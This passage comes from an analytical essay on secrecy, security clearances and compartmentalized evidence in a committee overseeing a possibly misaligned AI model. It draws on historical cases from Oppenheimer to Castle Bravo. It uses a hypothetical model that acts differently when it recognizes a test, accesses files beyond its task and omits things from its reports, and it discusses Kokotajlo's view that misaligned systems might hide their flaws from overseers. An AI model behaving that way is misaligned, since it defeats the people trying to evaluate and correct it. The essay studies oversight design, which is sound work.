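Even so, these figures give a sense of scale. Out of a hundred such researchers, about 63 began their studies abroad. If half of those have since become citizens, roughly 31 of the hundred would be ineligible for a Top Secret clearance, and about as many could apply but would have foreign ties to explain. The true split is uncertain. A committee with a few days to decide would need to know how many of the remaining researchers already hold a clearance, and there seems to be no public count.

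The rules also apply inside the company. If officials classify work on the model as Top Secret, the company's foreign researchers lose access to it, and they may include the people who understand the problem best. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a clearance drive sidelines some foreign employees, along with people sympathetic to AI safety. Someone would have to judge the second group untrustworthy to exclude them, since their citizenship would not disqualify them.

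### Oppenheimer's hearing

The best-known such decision concerned J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war and afterward chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission suspended his clearance in December and sent him a letter of charges. Nearly all the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his inconsistent accounts of a wartime approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, which his committee had advised against in 1949, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

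A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The Atomic Energy Commission had cleared its own lawyer, Roger Robb, in little more than a week. Robb could question Oppenheimer from classified documents that the defense had not seen, and the FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

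The board voted two to one against restoring J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. The majority found him loyal and discreet with secrets but thought his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to count against him. In June 1954, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with its only scientist, Henry Smyth, dissenting. The Commission based its decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, and denied that his views on the bomb had played any part.

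The case against Oppenheimer rested on more than his advice. He had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 to protect a friend, which any adjudicator would take seriously. But officials already knew most of the facts when they cleared him again in 1947, before the argument over the hydrogen bomb, and it is hard to believe they would have reopened his file if he had supported the weapon.

In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. Her department had inherited the Commission's records and duties. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but she did not reconsider whether he had been a security risk.

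### What a court can review

Oppenheimer did not sue, and a modern scientist in his position would probably struggle to get a court to consider the merits of his case. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988 by five votes to three. Thomas Egan's job at a submarine base required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because of his criminal record and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

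The Court held that the Board could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the required procedure. The Board could not decide whether Egan deserved the clearance. The Court reasoned that this was a prediction about what he might do with secrets, and that the law left such predictions to the executive branch unless Congress clearly provided otherwise.

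Lower courts have applied this well beyond the Board. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, a federal appeals court dismissed a man's religious discrimination claim in 2022 because it could not resolve the claim without examining the CIA's assessment of his reliability. The appeals court in Washington will not review an agency's judgment that someone is a risk, even if the person says the judgment violated the Constitution, but it can review the process the agency used to reach that judgment.

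In 2008 the Energy Department revoked the security clearance of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist at a naval nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh who had criticized US foreign policy and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. A senior official certified that giving him the normal hearing would harm national security. El-Ganayni argued that the department was punishing him for his speech. An appeals court ruled against him in 2010 because deciding why the department had acted would have required the court to review the reasons for the revocation, which it could not do.

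According to the National Law Review article, a company may no longer qualify for classified work if one of its officers loses a clearance. A chief executive on the ten-member committee who wanted to vote against the government would therefore have to consider the risk to the company's contract as well as to their own seat.

### The revocations of 2025

On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked any clearances held by John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and by 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter in 2020 about Hunter Biden's laptop. In April 2025 he did the same to Chris Krebs, who had led the cybersecurity agency CISA and had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. That order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced 37 more revocations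 on social media. *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) describes how one of the 37, Harry Hannah, who had spent 41 years in intelligence, learned from a friend that his clearance had been revoked. He says nobody has told him what he did wrong.

According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), a memorandum of March 22, 2025 on security clearances named Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment. Zaid had held a clearance for over two decades, and his clients often work for intelligence agencies. After the agencies revoked his clearance, he could no longer read a complaint he had helped one client write, and he turned new clients away.

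Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against him while the case continued (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Ali accepted that under *Egan* courts may not second-guess an agency's assessment of a person, but he found that the agencies had skipped the assessment on the President's instructions, solely because Zaid had worked for clients opposed to the government. He concluded that the government would probably lose on free speech, due process and the clients' right to choose a lawyer.

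The ruling offers only limited help to a dissenting committee member, because it depends on how crudely the government acted. If an agency with the same motive had opened a file, interviewed Zaid and written down a security concern, a judge might well have had nothing to review. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration would obey the order but might let agencies try again to revoke his clearance for new reasons.

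The government appealed in January 2026, and the court heard the case on May 14. That day, three judges also heard the government's appeals over executive orders against four law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, which had all won in the lower courts. The orders were meant to strip the firms' lawyers of clearances, keep them out of government buildings and threaten their clients' contracts. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* summarizes the government's position that courts cannot review a president's reason for revoking a clearance, even if the reason is race, religion or refusal to pay a million-dollar bribe. The judges appointed by Barack Obama pressed the government on this point. Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, doubted that precedent left the court any room to review such reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push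 to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026).

The appeals court had apparently not ruled on the law firms by November 19, when their lawyer, Paul Clement, was discussing what the administration might do after a divided decision (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). Zaid's appeal raises much the same issue, and no decision in it was found either.

### Spies, dissenters and silence

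The usual defense of this system is that somebody has to keep spies out and courts are badly placed to do it. AI companies have already had thefts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A clearance investigation looks for such undeclared ties, but it doesn't always find them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Some spies never apply because they expect to be caught, but nobody can count them.

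Revocation can also be a plausible response to a leak. In August 2026 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, alleging that he had told reporters about Air Force One's capabilities (CBS News, *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check the Pentagon's account of such a case, because the evidence is likely to be classified.

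Many cleared scientists have also disagreed with the government and kept their access. Isidor Rabi opposed the hydrogen bomb in stronger terms than Oppenheimer and succeeded him as chair of the advisory committee. Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos veteran, campaigned against the bomb in 1950 and against missile defense decades later. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen device, criticized many weapons programs while advising the government on secret work.

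This is good evidence that scientists who dissent do not usually lose their clearances. But these men were famous and the government needed them, so it is weaker evidence about junior researchers, or about anyone who saw what happened to Oppenheimer and decided to keep quiet.

To show such a chilling effect, researchers would need to compare what advisers said before and after a revocation, ideally alongside a similar group that had no reason to feel threatened. They could count written objections, complaints to inspectors general, and experts who turn down invitations to advise. Anonymous surveys could reach people who left no written record.

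There is little evidence of how revoking a clearance affects bystanders. Zaid's loss of clients shows only the effect on the target. Hannah believes the purpose was to frighten people still in service, but he can't know how many of them fell silent. The clearest change in behavior was among law firms, nine of which promised $940 million in free legal work to avoid orders like those against four others. Those orders also threatened the firms' clients and access to buildings, so the deals don't isolate the effect of losing a clearance.

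Cleared AI researchers could be surveyed about whether fear of losing their clearances makes them more careful about what they say. In 1955 Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens interviewed 2,451 social scientists at American colleges about the pressures of the McCarthy years, and many admitted that they had become more careful about what they said or wrote, though most had no clearance to lose. No comparable survey of cleared AI researchers appears to have been published, and there are so few of them that it would be difficult to keep their answers anonymous.

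## Compartments and evidence that no one sees whole

Even if every member has a clearance, compartments may force the committee to judge the model on partial evidence. How much this matters depends on what the evidence would have shown as a whole.

### Three warning signs

Suppose that experience with similar models suggests a 10 percent chance that this one is misaligned, and that each of three compartments holds one warning sign. One team has noticed that the model behaves better when it seems to recognize a test. A second has logged the model's attempts to open files it did not need. A third, working with the military, has found omissions in the model's reports. Suppose also that 60 percent of misaligned models show each sign, but only 20 percent of sound ones do.

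Now imagine 10,000 such models, of which 1,000 are misaligned:

| Signs known to be present | Misaligned models that fit | Sound models that fit | Chance of misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none checked | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| one | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| two | 360 | 360 | 50% |
| three | 216 | 72 | 75% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent sign multiplies the first number by three, so three signs give odds of 27 to 9, or 75 percent.

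If the committee has agreed to stop using the model once the chance of misalignment passes 50 percent, and the evidence in each compartment puts that chance at 25 percent, each team can honestly report that it has no grounds to call for a stop. The chair then has three reports in favor of continuing, although the combined evidence puts the chance at 75 percent. Asking the teams for their percentages wouldn't necessarily help, because the average would still be 25 percent. To reach 75 percent, the chair would have to know that all three teams started from the same 10 percent and that each then added evidence the others didn't have.

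Pooling the teams' findings can also reduce alarm. A sound model is twice as likely as a misaligned one to lack a given sign (80 percent against 40). If one team finds its sign and the other two look for theirs and find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 8 percent, slightly below where it started. A more cautious committee, with a shutdown threshold of 20 percent, would needlessly shut down the model if it saw only the first team's report.

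The 75 percent holds only if the signs are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one compartment does not make a false alarm in another more likely. At the other extreme, if all three teams used the same faulty test software, three signs are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance is still 25 percent.

Even a small overlap in sources greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that in one case out of ten the three signs have a common source, so they appear together or not at all, and that in the other nine they are independent. About 254 misaligned models and 245 sound ones would then show all three signs, and the chance that a model showing them is misaligned would drop from 75 percent to 51. If half the cases have a common source, it would drop to 30 percent. Three independent false alarms rarely occur together, so even an occasional common source accounts for most of the sound models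 that show all three signs.

Compartments make this harder to detect. A chair who has only three one-page summaries can't tell whether the teams used the same software, because that information is in the files. Dividing the evidence can therefore make a committee either too worried or not worried enough, and somebody has to compare the underlying records to find out which. Nobody would know the true percentages for a real model, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them.

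The obvious remedy is to let someone read all three files, but that person could also leak all three, which is what compartments are meant to prevent. American agencies deliberately shared more information after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst, was able to pass about 250,000 diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks.

### What groups do when they are free to talk

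The holders of the three files might fail to put the evidence together even if they met in one room and were free to talk. Psychologists have studied this problem with tasks called hidden profiles, which *Process gains in group decision making* defines as decisions on which a group could do better than its members could alone. Experimenters give out the facts so that each person's share points to the wrong option, although the full set points to the right one.

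Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the main rival had four of each. In one version, every student read everything, and 83 percent of groups picked the best candidate. In another, each student saw only two good points but all four bad points for the best candidate, and all four good points but only one bad point for the rival. Each group still had all the information between them and could discuss it freely. Only 24 percent of these groups picked the best candidate, about the same as the share of students who preferred that candidate before the discussion.

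Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of bringing it up, a fact known to one member of a group of four comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time. On a committee of ten, a fact known to everyone comes up 97 percent of the time. The ten members would almost certainly discuss what was in a summary they had all read, but might well never hear a detail from a compartment that only one of them had seen.

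Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned more of the facts they had in common than of the facts only one member held, and the difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. If that is a ratio of odds, as is usual in such analyses, a success rate of 80 percent with full information would correspond to about 33 percent with a hidden profile. Groups did better when more of the unshared facts came out, and it made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

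In later experiments, psychologists estimated that almost half of groups would still fail even if every relevant fact came out in the meeting, because people tend to judge new facts by the preference they already have. Reading a member into the third compartment an hour before the vote may therefore help less than giving her all three files at the start.

Professionals show at least part of the tendency seen in students choosing an imaginary candidate. In a 1996 study by James Larson and colleagues, doctors and medical students watched different recordings of a patient interview from their teammates and then discussed the diagnosis as a team. They brought up shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones. But the experimenters had arranged the facts to mislead, and nobody knows how often real evidence is distributed that way. Officials also know one another's jobs, so a chair can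 ask the person from the military program what she knows. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* warn that laboratory groups have generally had more information than real-world groups.

This last difference suggests that the experiments may understate the problem for a secret committee. The students failed to pool facts that they were allowed to share, while an official in a compartment may be forbidden to share them. Experiments of this kind cannot measure the combined effect or show what the secrecy protects, so one has to look at real programs.

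### Groves and Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He allowed people to learn only what they needed to know for their jobs, and most of the tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, didn't know what their work was for. Groves also liked the rule because it kept scientists working on their own problems instead of other people's.

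Groves accepted a looser arrangement at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer wanted his scientists to talk across groups, and he held a regular colloquium on the whole project. In exchange, they accepted the laboratory's isolation and censorship. The freedom proved useful in July 1944, when measurements by Emilio Segrè's group showed that plutonium from a reactor gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned gun design, which fired one piece of metal into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart too early. Oppenheimer told the staff, and within weeks he reorganized the laboratory around implosion. Groves's rule would have allowed someone to tell the gun's designers, but many of the people who moved to implosion had been working on other things and already understood the problem.

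Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* (1975) what could happen under the stricter rule. Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution around without any special care. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, which greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. An accident would not have been a nuclear explosion, but the radiation could have killed the people standing nearby. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and the plant's engineers changed their designs. Feynman told the story thirty years later and may have embellished it, but the physics is sound. The physicists who understood the danger worked in a different compartment from the plant,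 and they learned how the tanks were being handled only because Segrè visited.

Feynman also recalled that nobody had told the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They also changed their working methods, so secrecy can't fully explain the slow start.

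No one can say how much harm the compartments did overall. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had started the project, claimed after the war that they had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, but he loathed Groves and had no way to test his estimate. The benefits are easier to see. Machine operators at Oak Ridge knew too little to give much away, and the public did not learn of the bomb until the army had used it. The most damaging leaks of the bomb's design, from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, came out of Los Alamos, where people talked most freely, and Groves could reasonably have said that this was what he had been worried about.

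### The hostage rescue of 1980

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. A military task force spent five and a half months planning a rescue. On the night of April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left an aircraft carrier for Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert almost 600 nautical miles away. The mission required six working helicopters. One crew abandoned its helicopter on the way, another turned back, and a third helicopter arrived with a failed hydraulic pump. The commander called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

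Six senior officers who had taken no part in the mission then reviewed it, with access to all the intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the unclassified version of their findings, better known as the Holloway report after the admiral who chaired the review. It is unusually useful here because the reviewers explained the planners' reasons for each decision, then described an alternative and how it might have weakened secrecy.

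The reviewers found that the planners had, in effect, assessed their own plan. Early on, the task force had considered having a small group of experienced people criticize the plan as it developed, but decided against it so that fewer people would know. The Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officers, heard three briefings without the staff who would normally have examined such a plan for them. As far as the reviewers could discover, nobody wrote down a complete final plan, so the Chiefs had nothing to take back to their offices and study. The reviewers thought that a few carefully chosen critics would have improved the plan "without necessarily degrading security".

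Secrecy was also a strong reason not to hold a full rehearsal. The last practice for Desert One used two transport planes and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, more aircraft were on the ground, the engines were so loud people could hardly hear one another, and some pilots did not recognize the men giving them orders. The reviewers believed a full rehearsal could well have exposed such problems, although they did not think fixing the confusion would have changed the outcome.

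The clearest example of divided evidence is the task force's information about dust, which the pilots later said nobody had given them. The task force had a study of Iranian weather from December 1979, and its weather annex eventually included a table showing how often dust hung in the air, by place and month. To protect the secret, the weather team passed information to the pilots through an intelligence officer rather than directly. The pilots flew into two large clouds of dust, lost sight of each other and arrived up to 85 minutes late.

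Helicopter 5 turned back in the second cloud, about 25 minutes from clear air, after some of its instruments failed. The crew of the leading transport plane already knew that the weather at Desert One was good, but the helicopters were keeping radio silence and nobody told their crews. The pilot said afterward that he would probably have kept going if he had known, which would have given the mission a sixth working helicopter.

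The reviewers named mechanical failures and poor visibility, not compartments, as the direct causes of the mission's failure. They said that no single decision had caused it and that no alternative would have guaranteed success. They also doubted that letting the pilots meet the weather team would have changed what happened that night. Radio silence was meant to hide the helicopters from Iran, which is different from keeping the weather study from the pilots. Even with six helicopters, the force was so late that it might have run out of night. The reviewers criticized the improvised organization as well as the secrecy, and pointed out that an existing plan for such emergencies already provided for compartments.

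Others reached different conclusions. William Odom, a general on the White House staff who read the full report by Holloway's group, thought it raised grave doubts about whether the Joint Chiefs could plan such operations at all. *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* was more candid than he thought Holloway's group could be. Much later, in *Operation Eagle Claw*, Radvanyi blamed extreme compartmentalization, along with poor command arrangements and unreliable equipment.

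Some of the missing knowledge had nothing to do with secrecy. The crew of helicopter 6 abandoned it because a gauge indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade. Helicopters of that model had flown more than 38,000 hours without a cracked blade of this kind, but the crew apparently didn't know that. The reviewers suggested that an established squadron, with its own training and standards staff, might have looked into the matter. In another case, information was shared too freely. An unchecked report about Iranian radar reached the pilots directly and contradicted the intelligence analysts' conclusions.

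The secrecy did achieve its purpose. The rescue depended on reaching the embassy by surprise, and the plan stayed secret until after the accident at Desert One. *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* later credited those months of secrecy with creating a good chance of surprise. Nobody can say how many more people could have been told without a leak. The reviewers admitted this, called it their most controversial question, and concluded only that "slightly greater selectivity and flexibility" would have helped. They also knew the plan had failed, which makes any omission look worse. Still, showing the plan to a few more people seems a small risk compared with relying on five and a half months of planning that no outsider had tested.

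### Leningrad and Chernobyl

In the third case, a warning did not reach the people who needed it. The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, which held the reaction back. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil more water. This effect was stronger when operators had pulled most of the control rods out of the core.

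On November 30, 1975, the first large RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But a commission set up afterward called for work on a faster emergency shutdown, which suggests that its members knew the design was at fault. The operators had been running the reactor with far fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods in the core, the minimum later required at Chernobyl.

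The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revises an advisory group's earlier conclusions and reprints a Soviet commission's investigation. According to the commission, nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The advisory group found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the causes either. They believed the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power even across a very large core, and did not realize that going below it made the reactor dangerously unstable.

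On April 26, 1986, during a test at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the operators went well below this limit. The emergency shutdown then probably set off the final power surge, because each control rod had a graphite section at its lower end. When a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there.

Compartments can't explain why that fault was still there. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's own fourth reactor. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants, including Chernobyl, and announced that he would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. The restrictions never came, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

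There were many other causes. The design broke Soviet safety rules, and the regulator was too weak to enforce them. Until 1984 the nuclear safety committee was part of the ministry that oversaw the reactor's design. The operators also changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, which the IAEA group still considered a serious error. Knowing about Leningrad would have given them a much better reason to stop, but it's far from certain that they would have stopped, because they had already broken the rule about the rods once that day.

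It is also unclear how much of the silence was due to formal secrecy. The IAEA group blamed a lack of communication between the organizations that ran the plants, and did not mention classification in that finding. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* describes reactor accidents as state secrets that officials kept even from the industry's own managers and operators, and counts at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl. The two accounts are compatible, since people who know a subject is secret have good reason not to write about it to colleagues at another plant.

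This silence appears to have prevented much less harm than the secrecy in the American cases. The RBMK was related to reactors that made plutonium for weapons, so the ministry had some reason to keep details of the design from foreigners. But the engineers at Chernobyl already operated RBMKs, and it is hard to name a foreign threat that was averted by not telling them how an RBMK had failed at Leningrad.

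## Limits on outside advice and errors that go unreviewed

At Desert One and Chernobyl, someone in the organization knew something that the people in danger needed to know but didn't. A secret committee can also fail when every member has read the whole file but they all make the same mistake. An outsider might notice the mistake, but each outsider the committee brings in is one more person who could leak.

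### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that this dilemma will lead secret AI projects into disaster. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the end of the decade.

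He starts by claiming that whoever trains the first AGI will keep it secret for some months. When he wrote, he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects leaders to lengthen this delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. A company whose AI does much of the research also needs fewer people, so fewer could leak the secret. He admits that the claim fails if training is hard to hide, for example because the model learns from millions of customer conversations. The testing and auditing arrangements of 2026 weaken the claim a little, but tests tied to a release may never cover a model that the company uses only internally.

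In such a project, he continues, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the system is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They might have to decide whether a model that has behaved well so far is only pretending, or whether to pay for a redesign that would make the model's thoughts easier to monitor but the model less powerful. A small group can do this work well, and the people who built a model probably understand it better than anyone else. The argument therefore also depends on the group lacking something that outsiders could supply.

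Kokotajlo thinks the White House will know about the secret project, because a president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. But presidents can't assess a technical safety case themselves, and he expects the White House to bring in few outside experts, "since each one is a leak risk". Governments sometimes accept that risk, as they did with Bethe and Garwin, and Kokotajlo claims only that the White House won't bring in many experts by default.

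The last step in his argument is that some alignment failures would lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If the system is more capable than its makers and has wide access, one such failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He concludes that the project will most likely produce superhuman systems that are misaligned but that the people in charge believe are aligned. His rough percentages for the possible outcomes add up to 95 and refer to two categories he never defines, so it is hard to tell how likely he thinks each one is. He worries that if the systems do turn out to be aligned, the same few people will hold unprecedented power.

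This last step is the easiest to doubt, partly because Kokotajlo himself writes that nobody can yet predict what goals training will produce, or even measure them afterward. If so, ten thousand more researchers might not find the flaw either. He replies that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That would help a great deal if the flaw is merely hard to find, but not at all if nobody has the tools to find it.

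Others would object that announcing progress makes rivals race harder, as Kokotajlo himself used to think. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't, much as Stalin's government learned of the bomb. This only partly answers the objection, because a spy's report may be late, incomplete or wrong, and publication would give rivals confirmation. He concedes that his remedies, which include public safety cases and wide access for outside researchers, would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, though he would still keep the model weights from them. He says he is not confident in the argument as a whole, but trusts it more than any particular policy.

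### How many reviewers, and which ones

Adding reviewers makes a serious flaw less likely to go unnoticed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company's case for keeping the model in use contains such a flaw, and each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of catching it. One reviewer would miss it 80 percent of the time. If reviewers work independently, five would all miss it 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and 25 would all miss it 0.4 percent of the time.

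Adding reviewers helps less when they all come from one company, because they have often had the same training and used the same tests. If there is a 30 percent chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot all insiders share, twenty-five of them would miss it about 30 percent of the time, and a thousand would not do noticeably better.

If each reader also has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 5 percent with five readers and 22 percent with 25.

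| Readers | Miss the flaw if all are independent | Miss the flaw if insiders may share a blind spot | Chance of a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 insiders | 33% | 53% | 5% |
| 25 insiders | 0.4% | 30% | 22% |
| 5 insiders and 3 outsiders | 17% | 27% | 8% |
| 5 insiders and 5 outsiders | 11% | 17% | 10% |

If insiders have a 30 percent chance of sharing a blind spot, five insiders and three outsiders are slightly more likely to find the flaw than 25 insiders, at about a third of the leak risk. This assumes that the outsiders don't have the insiders' blind spot. If the outsiders had a 30 percent chance of sharing a different one, five insiders and five outsiders would miss the flaw 28 percent of the time, still slightly less often than 25 insiders. The outsiders also don't have to be as discreet as the insiders. If each of the three outsiders had a 3 percent chance of leaking, the group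 of eight would have a 13 percent risk of a leak.

The committee also has to weigh a missed flaw against a leak. Suppose the case has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw. Adding one outsider to five insiders lowers the chance of an undetected flaw from 5.3 percent to 4.2 percent and raises the chance of a leak from 4.9 percent to 5.9 percent. The outsider is therefore worth adding if missing a flaw would be at least about as bad as a leak. Adding a twenty-fifth insider to a group of 24 would be worthwhile only if missing a flaw were at least about 120 times as bad as a leak.

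More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound case, the chance of at least one objection is 23 percent with five reviewers and 72 percent with 25. With only days to decide, the ten members would need someone who could tell good objections from bad ones, and that person might miss the same errors as everyone else.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and leaks differ greatly in the damage they do. The calculation mostly shows that the committee should ask what a new reader knows or assumes that the current readers don't. Four American cases from the age of secret programs help show how often asking this would have mattered.

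### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942, while a small group of physicists was working out how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. If each reaction heated enough of the surrounding air to start another, the reactions might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this extremely unlikely, and the project went ahead. Almost nobody knew about the possible danger, even though it would have affected everyone on Earth.

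The best-known written calculation, report LA-602, dates from 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that reactions would add to a region of hot air with the energy that would escape as radiation. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

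Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed. Experimenters had measured how often nitrogen reacts with some lighter particles, and even the highest of those values was only about a sixteenth of what the report assumed. Even under this assumption, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. At the highest temperatures, losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6, but reaching those temperatures would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and another process would have cooled the air even then.

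Secrecy excluded all the physicists outside the project. They probably had no fact that would have changed the result, because nobody had made the missing measurement, but they could have checked the reasoning. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought somebody should check it, and they ended their report by calling further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental basis unsatisfactory. But the project already employed many of the world's best nuclear physicists, and one of them had raised the alarm.

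Secrecy therefore caused no error here, and the case is fair evidence that a closed group can get a very important question right. It doesn't show how often closed groups do, because nobody would have survived to record the failure if the physicists had been wrong. They also had well-tested laws of physics, which let them put an upper limit on their ignorance. Kokotajlo uses the same episode to make this point about AI, and predicts similar arguments in an AGI project "with fewer calculations and more speculation".

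### Castle Bravo

The physicists who designed a later bomb made an assumption that led them to dangerously underestimate its yield. The United States tested this hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Los Alamos expected a yield of five or six megatons (million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded about 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions. The explosion was much larger than expected, and the wind carried fallout toward inhabited islands. The fallout reached the inhabitants of Rongelap and other atolls, American servicemen,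 and 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the declared danger zone. One of the fishermen died that September.

Physicists without clearances could not have caught the mistake, because they did not know what the bomb contained. Anyone with a table of atomic masses could have shown that the lithium-7 reaction was possible, since it needs a neutron of just under three million electronvolts and the most energetic fusion neutrons have about fourteen million. But finding out how often the reaction happened required a measurement, and it is not clear that anyone without a clearance had made one. The historian Richard Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), reports that the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew recalled that the group that measured lithium had used a technique that missed the reaction.

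The direct cause was therefore a gap in the insiders' measurements that they had not noticed. Secrecy did not create the gap, but it removed one way of discovering it, since other laboratories might have repeated the measurement if they had known that it mattered. This is much weaker evidence against secrecy than Kokotajlo would need, but it is a good example of a shared blind spot, because a hundred more designers relying on the same lithium data would have made the same prediction.

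The designers could also have reduced the danger without telling anyone else. If they had followed LA-602's method and assumed that lithium-7 reacted freely, they would have predicted a larger explosion and could have cleared a larger area. The ten-member committee could do something similar by asking what would follow if the memo's least-tested assumption were wrong in the most dangerous direction.

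### The analysts who did not see the invasion plan

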